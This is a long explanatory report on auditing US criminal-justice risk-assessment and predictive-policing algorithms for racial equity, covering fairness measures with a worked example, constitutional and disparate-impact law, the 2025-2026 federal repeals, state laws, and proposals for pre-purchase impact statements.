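# Auditing criminal-justice algorithms for racial equity: legal proposals and audit design

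## What the tools do and what a racial equity audit measures

Police departments, courts, prisons and parole boards in the United States use algorithms to forecast crime. Some forecasts are about a person, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or have a new arrest within two years. Others are about a place, such as the blocks where burglaries are most likely tonight. Most of these tools learn from police and court records, in which Black Americans have much higher arrest rates than white Americans for nearly every kind of crime. People have disputed since about 2014 whether the tools preserve, enlarge or shrink that difference. A racial equity audit is a structured test of whether a tool, or its use, affects racial groups differently, and whether officials can justify or avoid any difference.

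### Two families of tool

A risk assessment tool is a formula that scores a person's chance of some future event, usually a new arrest. Parole boards began using such tools in the 1920s (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, 2017), and their spread to other stages of a criminal case sped up in the 2010s. When Mayson surveyed the field in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), most of the tools were still simple checklists, and machine-learning models were newer and rarer. COMPAS, a well-known commercial tool, turns the answers to about 137 questions into a rank from 1 to 10.

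*Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (Huq, 2019) gives examples from each stage. At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether to hold a defendant until trial, often with very little information, and the score estimates what would happen on release. At sentencing, Virginia has used a form covering age, felony record, offence type, employment and gender to steer low-risk nonviolent offenders towards alternatives such as probation and restitution. New Hampshire law requires a risk assessment of everyone on probation or parole, and the result helps set the length of active supervision. Pennsylvania's parole board began developing a machine-learning forecast in 2010. The First Step Act of 2018 brought risk scores into decisions about early release from federal prison.

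The consequences of a high score also vary, and an auditor has to know them before calling a racial gap a harm. At a bail hearing, a high score can mean jail. The federal courts' post-conviction tool is meant to guide supervision and reduce risk, so a high score there may be closer to a benefit, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

Predictive policing software, the other family of tools, forecasts where crime will occur (place-based) or who will be involved in it (person-based). HunchLab, which the New York police began piloting in 2015, combined past crime with the weather, the day of the week and the locations of bars and bus stops. PredPol, which Los Angeles adopted, uses mathematics from the study of earthquake aftershocks, so a crime in one spot raises the forecast for nearby streets. Commanders use the forecasts from both tools to decide where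 to send patrols. Chicago's person-based Strategic Subjects List ranked people already known to the police by their risk of involvement in a shooting, using data on whom they had been arrested with. District commanders received the names and chose what to do about them.

Good counts of current use are scarce. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) describes prediction tools as prevalent and says that courts and parole boards across the country use them, but gives no count. Huq's figure of more than 60 tools in use at sentencing dates from 2015. The firmest recent number is for software that redacts police reports and makes no predictions about people. California requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from reports with race-related details blacked out. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood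 (2026) found through public records requests that their redaction software had handled at least 119,030 cases in 2025. That figure gives some idea of how quickly a justice system can adopt software under legal pressure.

### Audit, validation, impact statement

People use these three terms loosely, and one study can do more than one of the jobs. They still answer different questions.

A validation study checks whether a tool works as its makers intend, which for a forecasting tool means whether it predicts. An evaluation of the Chicago pilot, which Huq cites, found that the list had picked out fewer than one percent of the people who later became homicide victims. This result shows that the list predicted very poorly, but it gives no information about race. A tool can also predict well and still flag one racial group at twice the rate of another.

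The California study shows how much a narrow validation and a racial equity audit can differ. Walia and her co-authors first checked compliance with state law, which requires the removal of names, skin colour, and explicit mentions of race. After redaction, only 3.3% of narratives still contained any of these. They then tested whether compliance served the law's purpose by measuring how well a model could still guess the arrested person's race from the redacted text. A good deal of racial signal remained because the law does not cover locations or other physical descriptions, and removing those as well eliminated 43.1% of it. A narrow validation would have ended with the compliance check, but a racial equity audit must also measure the effect of redaction and examine whether another design would have done better.

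An algorithmic impact statement comes earlier than an audit and helps a police department decide whether to adopt a tool at all. Selbst (2018), in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, modelled the idea on the environmental impact statements that US agencies must prepare. Before adopting a predictive policing system, a department would publish a study of the reasonable alternatives, including buying nothing, that covers how well each works and whom it might burden. The public could comment on the study. An audit usually measures how an existing tool, or a version ready for use, affects different groups.

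### The measures

Most audits of a risk assessment tool start by sorting people into four groups. The auditor picks a cut-off score, counts everyone above it as flagged, and checks who has a new arrest within a set period, such as two years. Each person is then either flagged or unflagged, with or without a new arrest. Almost every measure in the field is the number of people in one of these groups divided by some total, and most of the confusion comes from the choice of total.

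The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome, here a new arrest, and doesn't depend on the tool. The *flag rate* is the share of the whole group that the tool marks as high risk. The *false positive rate* is the share of people with no new arrest who were flagged. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who did have a new arrest. The last two are easy to confuse because both concern mistaken flags, but they answer different questions. A person who stays out of trouble would use the false positive rate to find the odds of being wrongly flagged, while a judge who sees a flag would use precision to judge how likely the flagged person is to have a new arrest. The *catch rate* is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had flagged. The rest are its misses.

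Measuring *calibration* requires the full range of scores. A tool is calibrated if people with the same score have the same outcome rate regardless of race, so a score of 7 means the same for Black and white defendants.

A *single risk threshold* is a rule for using the score that applies the same cut-off to everyone. Its definition does not involve counting outcomes. In Mayson's illustration, if an 8% chance of arrest for a violent crime makes a white defendant "high risk", it must do the same for a Black defendant. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, also supports the rule with a calculation. Suppose preventing a violent crime has a benefit of 1 and each detention does harm *c*, a fraction of that benefit. Detaining a person whose risk is *r* then yields a net benefit of *r* − *c* on average, which is positive exactly when *r* is above *c*,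 regardless of race. Two cut-offs would mean detaining some people when the expected harm exceeds the benefit, or releasing some when the benefit of detention exceeds the harm. The paper acknowledges that the proof covers only immediate harms and benefits, not long-run effects on a community. The proof also does not determine the value of *c*. The paper treats that as a policy decision, separate from estimating risk, and suggests that a single parent might merit a higher threshold because their detention does more harm than that of someone without children.

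### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people. Within two years, 500 people in A are arrested again, a base rate of 50%, and 300 people in B are, a base rate of 30%. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the people who are rearrested, and its precision, the share of flagged people who are rearrested, is also 60%.

So in A the tool correctly flags 300 people. If 60% of its flags are correct, it flags 500 people, 200 of them mistakenly. In B it correctly flags 180 people, so at the same rate it flags 300, 120 of them mistakenly.

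| Measure | Group A | Group B | Name for equality on this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 300 of 1,000 = 30% | |
| Flag rate | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 300 of 1,000 = 30% | Statistical parity |
| Catch rate | 300 of 500 = 60% | 180 of 300 = 60% | Equal opportunity |
| Precision | 300 of 500 = 60% | 180 of 300 = 60% | Predictive parity |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 120 of 700 ≈ 17% | Predictive equality |

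Flagged people are equally likely to have a new arrest in both groups, and the tool flags the same share of those who will have one. Yet among people who will have no new arrest, those in A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in B. This gap arises without anyone treating A more harshly, because A has more mistaken flags (200 against 120) and fewer people with no new arrest (500 against 700).

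The table also shows how precision differs from calibration. Among unflagged people, 40% in A have a new arrest (200 of 500), compared with about 17% in B (120 of 700). If the tool's only outputs were "high" and "low", its precision would be equal across groups, because "high" would correspond to the same rate of new arrests in both, but it would fail calibration because "low" would not. A score with more levels could still be calibrated if most of A's unflagged people scored just below the cut-off and most of B's scored near the bottom of the scale.

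### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova put the relation into one formula:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate. The base rate is p, so p / (1 − p) is the number of people with the outcome for each person without it. PPV is the positive predictive value, or precision, and (1 − PPV) / PPV is the number of mistaken flags for each correct one. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool did not flag, so 1 − FNR is the catch rate. The formula gives 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.40 for A and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.17 for B. The last two terms are the same for both, so the difference in false positive rates comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

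Therefore, if base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, two groups with equal catch rates cannot have both equal precision and equal false positive rates. Perfect prediction avoids this conflict because precision is then 100%, which makes the middle term zero, so neither group has any false positives.

Summaries of the result often omit the condition about catch rates, but it matters. If an agency wants 60% precision in both groups and also wants to lower A's false positive rate to B's 17%, it can do both by letting A's catch rate fall from 60% to about 26%. The tool would then miss about 371 of the 500 people in A with a new arrest, up from 200. The agency could not instead raise B's false positive rate to A's 40% at the same precision, because B's catch rate would have to be 140%. Mayson gives a small example of the same tradeoff, with ten people in one group and about as many in the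 other. Precision and false positive rates are equal or nearly equal across the groups, but the tool catches every rearrest in one group and only half in the other.

The agency can instead give up equal precision. If it flags 460 people in B, 280 of them mistakenly, both groups have a false positive rate of 40% and a catch rate of 60%. But only 39% of flags in B are then correct, and a judge who knows this has a reason to interpret the same flag differently depending on the defendant's race. Chouldechova nonetheless thinks this may be the best trade-off, at least in some cases, and uses Florida data to show that allowing a modest difference in precision makes a wide range of error rates possible.

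In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a companion result for scores without a cut-off. They set three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across the two groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores for people who do not. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

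The example above shows why. If each score is a probability, calibration forces the average score in a group to equal its base rate. If people with a new arrest have the same average score *x* in both groups, and people without one have the same average score *y*, then A requires 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5 and B requires 0.3*x* + 0.7*y* = 0.3. The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, so the tool would have to score everyone 0 or 1 and always be right. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that meeting the conditions approximately requires something close to one of the two special cases, and that the theorem holds however the scores are produced, even if a judge estimates risk by instinct.

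Equal flag rates pose a similar problem. If risk is distributed differently in two groups, a single cut-off will generally flag a different share of each, and equalising the shares requires a separate cut-off for each group. The same is true of equalising false positive rates. In an example from Corbett-Davies et al., a court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6.

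An auditor therefore cannot conclude from a gap on one measure that a tool was built badly, or from equality on one measure that it is fair. In the 2016 public dispute over COMPAS, for example, journalists cited false positive rates and the manufacturer cited precision.

### Rearrest is a record of policing too

The outcome data, taken at face value so far, are an imperfect record of crime. The tools are supposed to forecast crime, but they usually forecast arrest, because nobody has a list of who committed which crimes. Mayson reports that in 2017 US police cleared by arrest about 46% of the violent offences and 18% of the property offences in their records. Many crimes never reach those records, and some arrests are mistaken. Whether someone is arrested again therefore depends on both what they did and where the police were looking.

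Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it far more often. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) uses a stylised model to examine how such differences in enforcement affect risk tools. Living in a heavily policed neighbourhood raises a person's chance of rearrest, so adding the neighbourhood to a tool improves its forecasts of rearrest, but it can make its forecasts of crime worse.

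It is less clear how much this matters for serious violence. Some criminologists, including Beck and Blumstein, have concluded that arrests for violent offences could be an almost racially unbiased measure of who commits them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) weakens that conclusion with evidence that the likelihood of arrest for a violent crime varies with features of the offence, including the offender's race.

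The effect on an audit can be large. Suppose that 600 people in each of groups A and B actually reoffend, but police arrest 500 of them in A and only 300 in B. The table above would look the same. Suppose also that the undetected offenders are spread evenly among the flagged and unflagged people with no new arrest. Then 68% of the flagged people in A have reoffended, against 77% in B. Precision looked equal only because the table was based on arrests. The false positive rates stay at 40% and 17%, but a difference in base rates can no longer explain the gap, because the true base rates are equal and the tool is harder on A. Other assumptions about who escapes arrest would give different figures, and an auditor cannot tell from the audit data alone which assumptions are right.

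One partial remedy is to estimate the crimes that did not lead to an arrest. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) does this for people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. For each type of offence, it divides the number of arrests in a demographic group by that group's arrest rate, which comes from national surveys on crime victimisation and drug use. Ten arrests at a rate of one arrest per twenty offences imply 200 offences. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the survey's arrest rate, and a national rate may be wrong for a single county.

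Legal scholars disagree about what to do when no such estimate is reliable. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that a fairness adjustment that makes a tool less accurate at predicting rearrest may not make it less accurate at predicting crime, so the apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy is partly a product of bad measurement. Racial gaps in arrest data may come from unequal enforcement, unequal rates of offending, or both. Mayson argues that adjusting a tool's output to a preferred pattern without knowing the actual rates produces results that match neither the data nor any demonstrable reality. If the records cannot fairly represent the crime that matters, she would stop using them to predict it. Short of that, an auditor can at least state exactly which outcome the figures use, since any new arrest, a new arrest for violence, and a new conviction will each give different base rates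 and so a different table.

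## Legal tests for racial disparity in the United States

Whether a gap in flag rates or false positive rates is unlawful depends on which law applies. The US Constitution chiefly restricts disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race. Some statutes and regulations also restrict disparate impact, which means a neutral rule's disproportionate effect on a group, unless the people who use the rule can justify it. Audits matter far more in disparate impact cases because they measure effects and reveal little about motives. Since April 2025, the federal government has been withdrawing from disparate impact law almost everywhere it can, and most of the disparate impact law that still applies to police and courts is state law.

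### Discriminatory purpose under the Constitution

The Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause binds the states, and the Supreme Court holds the federal government to the same guarantee. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington, D.C., police force challenged a verbal test that they failed about four times as often as white applicants did. They lost because they had no evidence that anyone had chosen the test to keep them out. The Court held that a neutral law does not violate the Constitution merely because it burdens one race more than another; someone must have adopted or kept it for a discriminatory purpose.

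In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court held that discriminatory purpose requires officials to have acted at least partly "because of" a policy's effect on a group. Knowing about the effect is not enough, so an agency does not violate the Constitution merely by keeping a tool after an audit shows a wide gap. A court may still consider the gap as evidence of purpose, along with the history of the decision and any departures from normal procedure.

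The Court applied this rule to criminal punishment in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Warren McCleskey, a Black man on death row in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. In the raw figures, 11% of defendants charged with killing a white person received a death sentence, compared with 1% of those charged with killing a Black person. Differences between the crimes could have explained some of this gap, so the researchers ran regressions that controlled for as many as 230 nonracial factors. The Court singled out a model with 39 of these factors, in which the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white.

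The Court assumed that the study was sound but ruled against McCleskey, five to four. It held that he had to prove that the people who decided his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, acknowledged that courts accept statistics as proof of intent in disputes over jury selection and employment. But he reasoned that those disputes involve fewer decision-makers and fewer variables, and that the decision-maker can explain its decisions in court. Capital juries, he argued, are each different and weigh countless features of a case.

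Powell's distinction is weaker for an algorithm. One formula scores every defendant, and anyone with access to it can rerun it to find which inputs produce a racial gap. But rerunning it will not show why someone chose those inputs, and a judge usually makes the final decision after seeing the score.

Getting the data is a separate obstacle. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants facing federal crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles said that prosecutors had singled them out by race. They pointed out that the defendant was Black in all 24 such cases that the local federal public defender's office had closed in 1991. They sought the government's files to test the claim, but the Supreme Court refused because they had not identified people of other races whom prosecutors could have charged in the same way but did not. So a defendant needs some evidence of unequal treatment before a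 court will order the disclosure that might prove it. In cases about sting operations with invented drug stash houses, three federal appeals courts have since required less evidence for disclosure when the claim is against police or federal agents rather than prosecutors.

Statistics have occasionally helped plaintiffs win policing cases. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal trial judge considered 4.4 million police stops, more than 80% of which were of Black or Hispanic people, and found that the city had violated the Equal Protection Clause. The plaintiffs also had evidence about motive. Commanders had told officers to stop "the right people", and the department had used the race of local crime suspects to guide whom it stopped.

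Huq argues that the two things constitutional courts look for, intent and racial classification, both fit algorithms badly. The intent test depends on a person whose motives a court can examine, but a risk tool is the work of a vendor, its statisticians and the agency that bought it, and it learns from thousands of earlier decisions by police officers. Bias in those decisions can affect the scores even if none of the tool's designers intended it. To find a racial classification, courts check whether race is among the inputs. A designer can pass that check by deleting race, but neighbourhood and arrest history may still give the tool much the same information. Adding race, even to make scores more accurate for Black defendants, invites the strictest review that courts apply. Whether officials may lawfully use race for that purpose is disputed, but designers have a perverse incentive because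 ignoring a racial gap carries less constitutional risk than using race to close it.

### The disparate impact test

Employment law offers a test based on effects. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs where neither had much to do with performance. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company. It read Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on job discrimination, to cover practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress wrote this effects-based test into the statute in 1991.

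The test has three steps. The challenger must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the challenger can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

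For a pretrial risk tool, the disparity would usually be a racial gap in flag rates or detention rates. The challenger would have to identify which practice causes it, since the score, the cut-off and the judge's use of the score could each be responsible. The county would justify the tool with validation evidence. The difference between arrest and crime then becomes a legal problem, because evidence that a tool predicts rearrest does not fully prove that it predicts danger. To show a less discriminatory alternative, an auditor must go beyond comparing racial groups and find or build a substitute, then measure both its racial gap and how well it works. The substitute could be a tool that predicts only violent rearrest, a higher cut-off, or court-date reminders for people whom the court would otherwise jail.

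The test is now used well beyond hiring. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* lists age discrimination, lending and housing among the areas where courts or agencies have used it. The housing regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Discriminatory effect prohibited*, covers a practice that "actually or predictably" results in a disparate impact, which would let a challenger rely on a forecast of a tool's effects. None of these laws covers arrests, bail decisions or sentences.

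Lawyers also disagree about how hard each step should be to satisfy. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel set out a very narrow version of the test in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026). On its reading, an employer needs only a rational reason for a practice, and tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related. It would require the challenger to prove that the practice, rather than outside factors, caused the gap, and that the proposed alternative is equally effective once its cost is taken into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the challenger loses.

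Few risk tools would fail that version of the test. A tool that predicts rearrest only somewhat better than chance would probably count as rational. Its makers could also argue that unequal policing caused the gap and that the tool merely reflected it. The opinion concerns employment, and *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) explains that it changes neither Title VII nor the right of private plaintiffs to sue. The Office of Legal Counsel does accept that refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller racial effect can support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. If an audit finds such an alternative and an agency refuses to adopt it, the finding and the refusal could therefore become evidence in a case about intent.

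### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for when a disparity requires justification comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion tests. Enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). For example, if an employer hires 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.70, which is below the threshold. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, but differences based on small numbers should be interpreted with caution.

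In hiring, everyone agrees that being selected is the good outcome. In criminal justice, an auditor can count either the people a court detains or the people it releases, and the ratio between racial groups' rates depends on which the auditor counts.

| Detention rates in the two groups | Ratio of release rates | Ratio of detention rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 90 / 95 ≈ 0.95 | 10 / 5 = 2.00 |
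| 50% and 30% | 50 / 70 ≈ 0.71 | 50 / 30 ≈ 1.67 |
| 95% and 90% | 5 / 10 = 0.50 | 95 / 90 ≈ 1.06 |

The two groups' rates differ by five percentage points in both rows. In the top row, one group is twice as likely to be jailed, yet the release rates easily pass the four-fifths rule. In the bottom row, the release rates fail the rule badly, although the detention rates look nearly equal.

The top row illustrates a general problem. If a court detains fewer than 20% of the worse-off group, it releases more than 80% of them, so the ratio of release rates cannot fall below 0.8 even if the court detains nobody in the other group. An agency that reports only release rates therefore always passes the rule while detention is rare. An auditor should report the ratios for both release and detention, along with the rates themselves.

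The middle row uses the flag rates of groups A and B from the worked example above, assuming the court detains everyone the tool flags. Because the base rates differ, the tool fails the four-fifths rule even though its precision and catch rate are the same in both groups. In employment law, the rule only helps decide whether the employer has to justify its selection practice.

The 80% rule's official standing is now in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines' requirements for validating tests are unconstitutional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, had sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the federal regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in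 January 2027, and the Commission said that rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret the Guidelines. Auditors can still use 80% as a rough convention even if the Guidelines are rescinded, but it was never a legal standard for bail or policing.

### Title VI and the repeal of 2025

Police and courts that received federal money were once subject to the disparate impact test. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal funds, and most large police departments and state court systems receive some. In 1966 the Justice Department adopted regulations under Title VI that covered more than intentional discrimination. They barred recipients from using "criteria or methods of administration which have the effect of subjecting individuals to discrimination". A risk score or a patrol forecast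 could easily count as such a criterion or method.

*Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) made the Title VI regulations much harder to enforce. Martha Sandoval had sued Alabama for giving its driving-licence test only in English. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination and that private people cannot sue to enforce the broader regulations. It assumed without deciding that the regulations were valid. Since then, only the federal government has been able to enforce them, by investigating recipients of federal money and threatening to withdraw it.

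On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it and told the Attorney General to begin repealing the Title VI regulations. The Department of Justice (2025) published its final rule on 10 December, effective the same day. The rule made four substantive changes to the list of prohibited practices in section 42.104 of title 28 of the federal regulations:

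| Provision | What it covered | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(2) | Criteria or methods with a discriminatory effect | Deleted in full |
| (b)(3) | Choosing sites for facilities with a discriminatory "purpose or effect" | "Or effect" deleted in both places |
| (b)(6) | Affirmative action, required after past discrimination and otherwise permitted | Deleted in full |
| (c)(2) | Employment practices in programmes whose federal aid is not mainly for jobs | Deleted in full |

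The department gave legal and practical reasons and said each would justify the repeal on its own. Title VI bans only intentional discrimination, so in the department's view a regulation that bans more does not carry out the statute. It also argued that fear of liability leads recipients to monitor racial outcomes and adjust their decisions to equalize them, which the Equal Protection Clause forbids. Its practical reasons were confusion and the cost of compliance.

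The Department of Justice kept a provision, important for audits, that recipients should have racial and ethnic data available on who benefits from their programmes. The department says that officials and private plaintiffs may use such data to help prove intentional discrimination. A police department therefore cannot cite the repeal as a reason to stop recording race.

Other departments followed in 2026. The Department of Transportation deleted its effects provision through a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 11 June. That change affects policing because the department's highway safety grants help pay for traffic enforcement. The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule on 23 July, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, which tracks the repeals,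 also lists rescissions by the departments of the Interior, Commerce and Agriculture and a proposal to withdraw the housing regulation.

### The Safe Streets Act regulations

The December 2025 rule left in place a close copy of the deleted provision. The Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968, the source of much federal grant money for police, has its own ban on discrimination and its own regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in Federally Assisted Programs* (1980). As of 17 July 2026, section 42.203(e) of those regulations still barred recipients from using criteria or methods with discriminatory effects. An appendix in the Code of Federal Regulations traces that section to the Title VI provision that the Justice Department has cut back. If a grant pays for even one project, the regulations cover the whole agency, such as a police department or a department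 of corrections.

Tiwari, in *Disparate-Impact Liability for Policing*, argues that the Safe Streets Act itself, and not only the regulation, imposes disparate impact liability. Tiwari relies on the Act's text and purposes, what Congress understood by "discrimination", later legislation, and how agencies have read the Act. If the liability comes from the statute, *Sandoval* need not bar private suits, because the Act lets an injured person sue after going through an administrative complaint.

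A court could well disagree, because the Act's ban uses nearly the same words as Title VI, and the Supreme Court has read those words to prohibit only intentional discrimination. The Safe Streets regulation formally remains in effect for now, but the executive order tells agencies to put little effort into enforcing any disparate impact rule.

### The argument over the repeal

Critics of the repeal say that a ban on intentional discrimination does not cover much of what disparate impact law was meant to address. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program points to neutral policies that nobody adopted in bad faith but whose effects stem from earlier discrimination. A risk tool trained on decades of arrest records closely fits that description. The Justice Department used to defend the regulations on similar grounds. Its *Title VI Legal Manual* quoted President Kennedy's 1963 message to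 Congress, which objected to spending public funds in any way that "results in racial discrimination", a phrase that refers to effects.

The Department of Justice replies that unequal results can still serve as evidence of intent. That is true, but *McCleskey* and *Armstrong* show that such evidence will seldom be enough in a criminal case. The department's better argument is that the threat of disparate impact suits gives institutions an incentive to discriminate by race. The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The city feared a disparate impact suit, and the Supreme Court found that it had discriminated by race in trying to avoid one. A county that scrapped a risk tool purely because of its flag rates might face a similar complaint. But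 the three-step test did not require New Haven to act on the raw gap. The city could have defended the exam as job-related, and the Court found no strong evidence that it would have lost.

The Department of Justice describes its use of the now-repealed disparate impact regulations since *Sandoval* as "minimal and sporadic". It counted just over 100 active Title VI investigations and compliance reviews for the fiscal years 2020 to 2024, when it was making thousands of grants a year, and it does not track how many involved disparate impact alone. Critics answer that a rule can deter even when few cases are brought. Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that school districts may be more likely to keep a harmful policy if they know nobody will investigate it. The department also has fewer staff to investigate. *Remedies Abandoned*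 (Walk, 2026), a report for Human Rights Watch, found that its Civil Rights Division had lost about 75% of its attorneys.

The Justice Department took no public comment on its rule, relying on an exception for matters relating to grants. A court reviewing the rule would have to decide whether that exception covers a change in what counts as discrimination. In a related area, housing advocates sued in May 2026 over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rewrite of its disparate impact rules for lending, according to ABC News. There is also some tension in the government's position. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Attorney General Pam Bondi advised recipients of federal funds in July 2025 to evaluate the racial impact of their neutral criteria, which is hard to do without something like an audit.

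### State law

In *McCleskey*, Powell wrote that such statistical arguments should be presented to legislatures. California's legislature eventually took them up in the Racial Justice Act of 2020, and criticised the decision by name in the Act's findings. The Act applies to charges, convictions and sentences, and a defendant does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

Two parts of the Act require comparisons between racial groups. The first applies when a defendant was charged with or convicted of a more serious offence than similarly situated people of other races, and prosecutors in the county more often seek or obtain convictions for more serious offences against people of the defendant's race. The second makes the same comparison for sentences and also covers disparities by the race of the victim, which Baldus and his colleagues had found in Georgia. Under amendments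 passed in 2022, the defendant must show a "significant difference", and the prosecution can respond with race-neutral reasons. Statistical significance helps but is not required, which matters in counties with few cases.

The amendments also exclude a factor from counting as a race-neutral reason if systemic or institutional racial bias has influenced it. This could make it harder to justify a disparity with risk scores. Suppose Black defendants in a county receive longer sentences for the same offence, and prosecutors attribute this to the defendants' higher risk scores. The defence could respond that the scores rest on arrest records shaped by unequal policing, and the court would have to examine the tool to decide. A judge must also consider evidence that biased policing affected a defendant's conviction history, which is an input to nearly every such tool.

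Defendants can also get data more easily than under *Armstrong*. In *Young v. Superior Court* (2022), a Black man facing a drug charge after a traffic stop sought records on how the local prosecutor had treated others. California's Court of Appeal held that he needed to show only a plausible factual foundation that a violation might have occurred. In *Mosby v. Superior Court* (2024), a death-penalty case from Riverside County, the same court held that county statistics combined with examples of similar cases were enough to get a full hearing. Judges who find a violation can reduce charges, vacate a sentence or rule out the death penalty. But the Act gives no general right to challenge a patrol forecast or a decision to hold someone before trial.

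Illinois comes closer to replacing what the Justice Department deleted. Its Civil Rights Act of 2003, passed after *Sandoval*, bars state and local governments from using criteria or methods with a discriminatory effect and lets individuals sue. Chicago residents sued under it, alleging that the city's deployment of police officers left minority neighbourhoods with slower responses to emergency calls. In *Central Austin Neighborhood Association v. City of Chicago* (2013), an appeals court reinstated the suit after a trial judge dismissed it. Place-based software also allocates officers among neighbourhoods, so its use could plausibly face a similar claim.

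New Jersey moved in the opposite direction from the federal government in December 2025, when its Division on Civil Rights adopted detailed disparate impact rules under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rules cover employment, housing, credit, contracting and public accommodations, and they follow the usual sequence of disparity, justification and alternative. The division had already stated in January 2025 guidance that the statute applies to automated decision tools. The rules do not mainly concern criminal justice, but a New Jersey appeals court held in 2004 that a police department is a place of public accommodation. Challengers may therefore be able to use the rules against police departments, though applying them to courts and sentencing would be harder.

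State judges can also interpret their own constitutions as offering more protection than the federal one. In *State v. Gregory* (2018), the Washington Supreme Court struck down the state's death penalty, relying in part on a regression study that found Black defendants were roughly four times as likely as others to be sentenced to death. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known state decision about a risk score, the defendant argued that using COMPAS at his sentencing denied him due process, and the court did not test the tool for racial disparity. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS, provided they receive written warnings, including one that studies have questioned whether it disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.

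Executive Order 14281 may eventually affect state law. It directs the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state disparate impact rules, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. New Jersey's rules on jobs, housing and credit are more likely targets than California's Act because they overlap with federal statutes. It would be harder to argue that federal statutes override the Act, which regulates the state's own prosecutions, an area where Congress has legislated little.

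## Scholars' proposals on who should audit, when, and what must be published

Few of these laws require an agency to look for a racial gap before someone complains, and police departments have little reason to do so on their own. In 2016 the Chicago police said their list had predicted more than 70% of the city's shooting victims that year. But according to Selbst, the only two independent evaluations, in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no benefit over ordinary policing. Legal scholars have proposed several ways to make agencies investigate, but they disagree about who should do the work, whether it should come before or after a purchase, and how much of it the public should see.

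### Studying a tool before buying it

Selbst modelled his algorithmic impact statement on the environmental impact statements that the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to complete before approving major projects. When he wrote, federal regulations listed six requirements for an environmental statement, and he would apply five of them to police software. A department would have to examine all reasonable alternatives, describe each in enough detail to compare them, include the option of doing nothing, name its preferred option in a draft, and propose ways to reduce any harm. The sixth requirement covers alternatives that only another agency could carry out, which seldom matters when a police department buys software.

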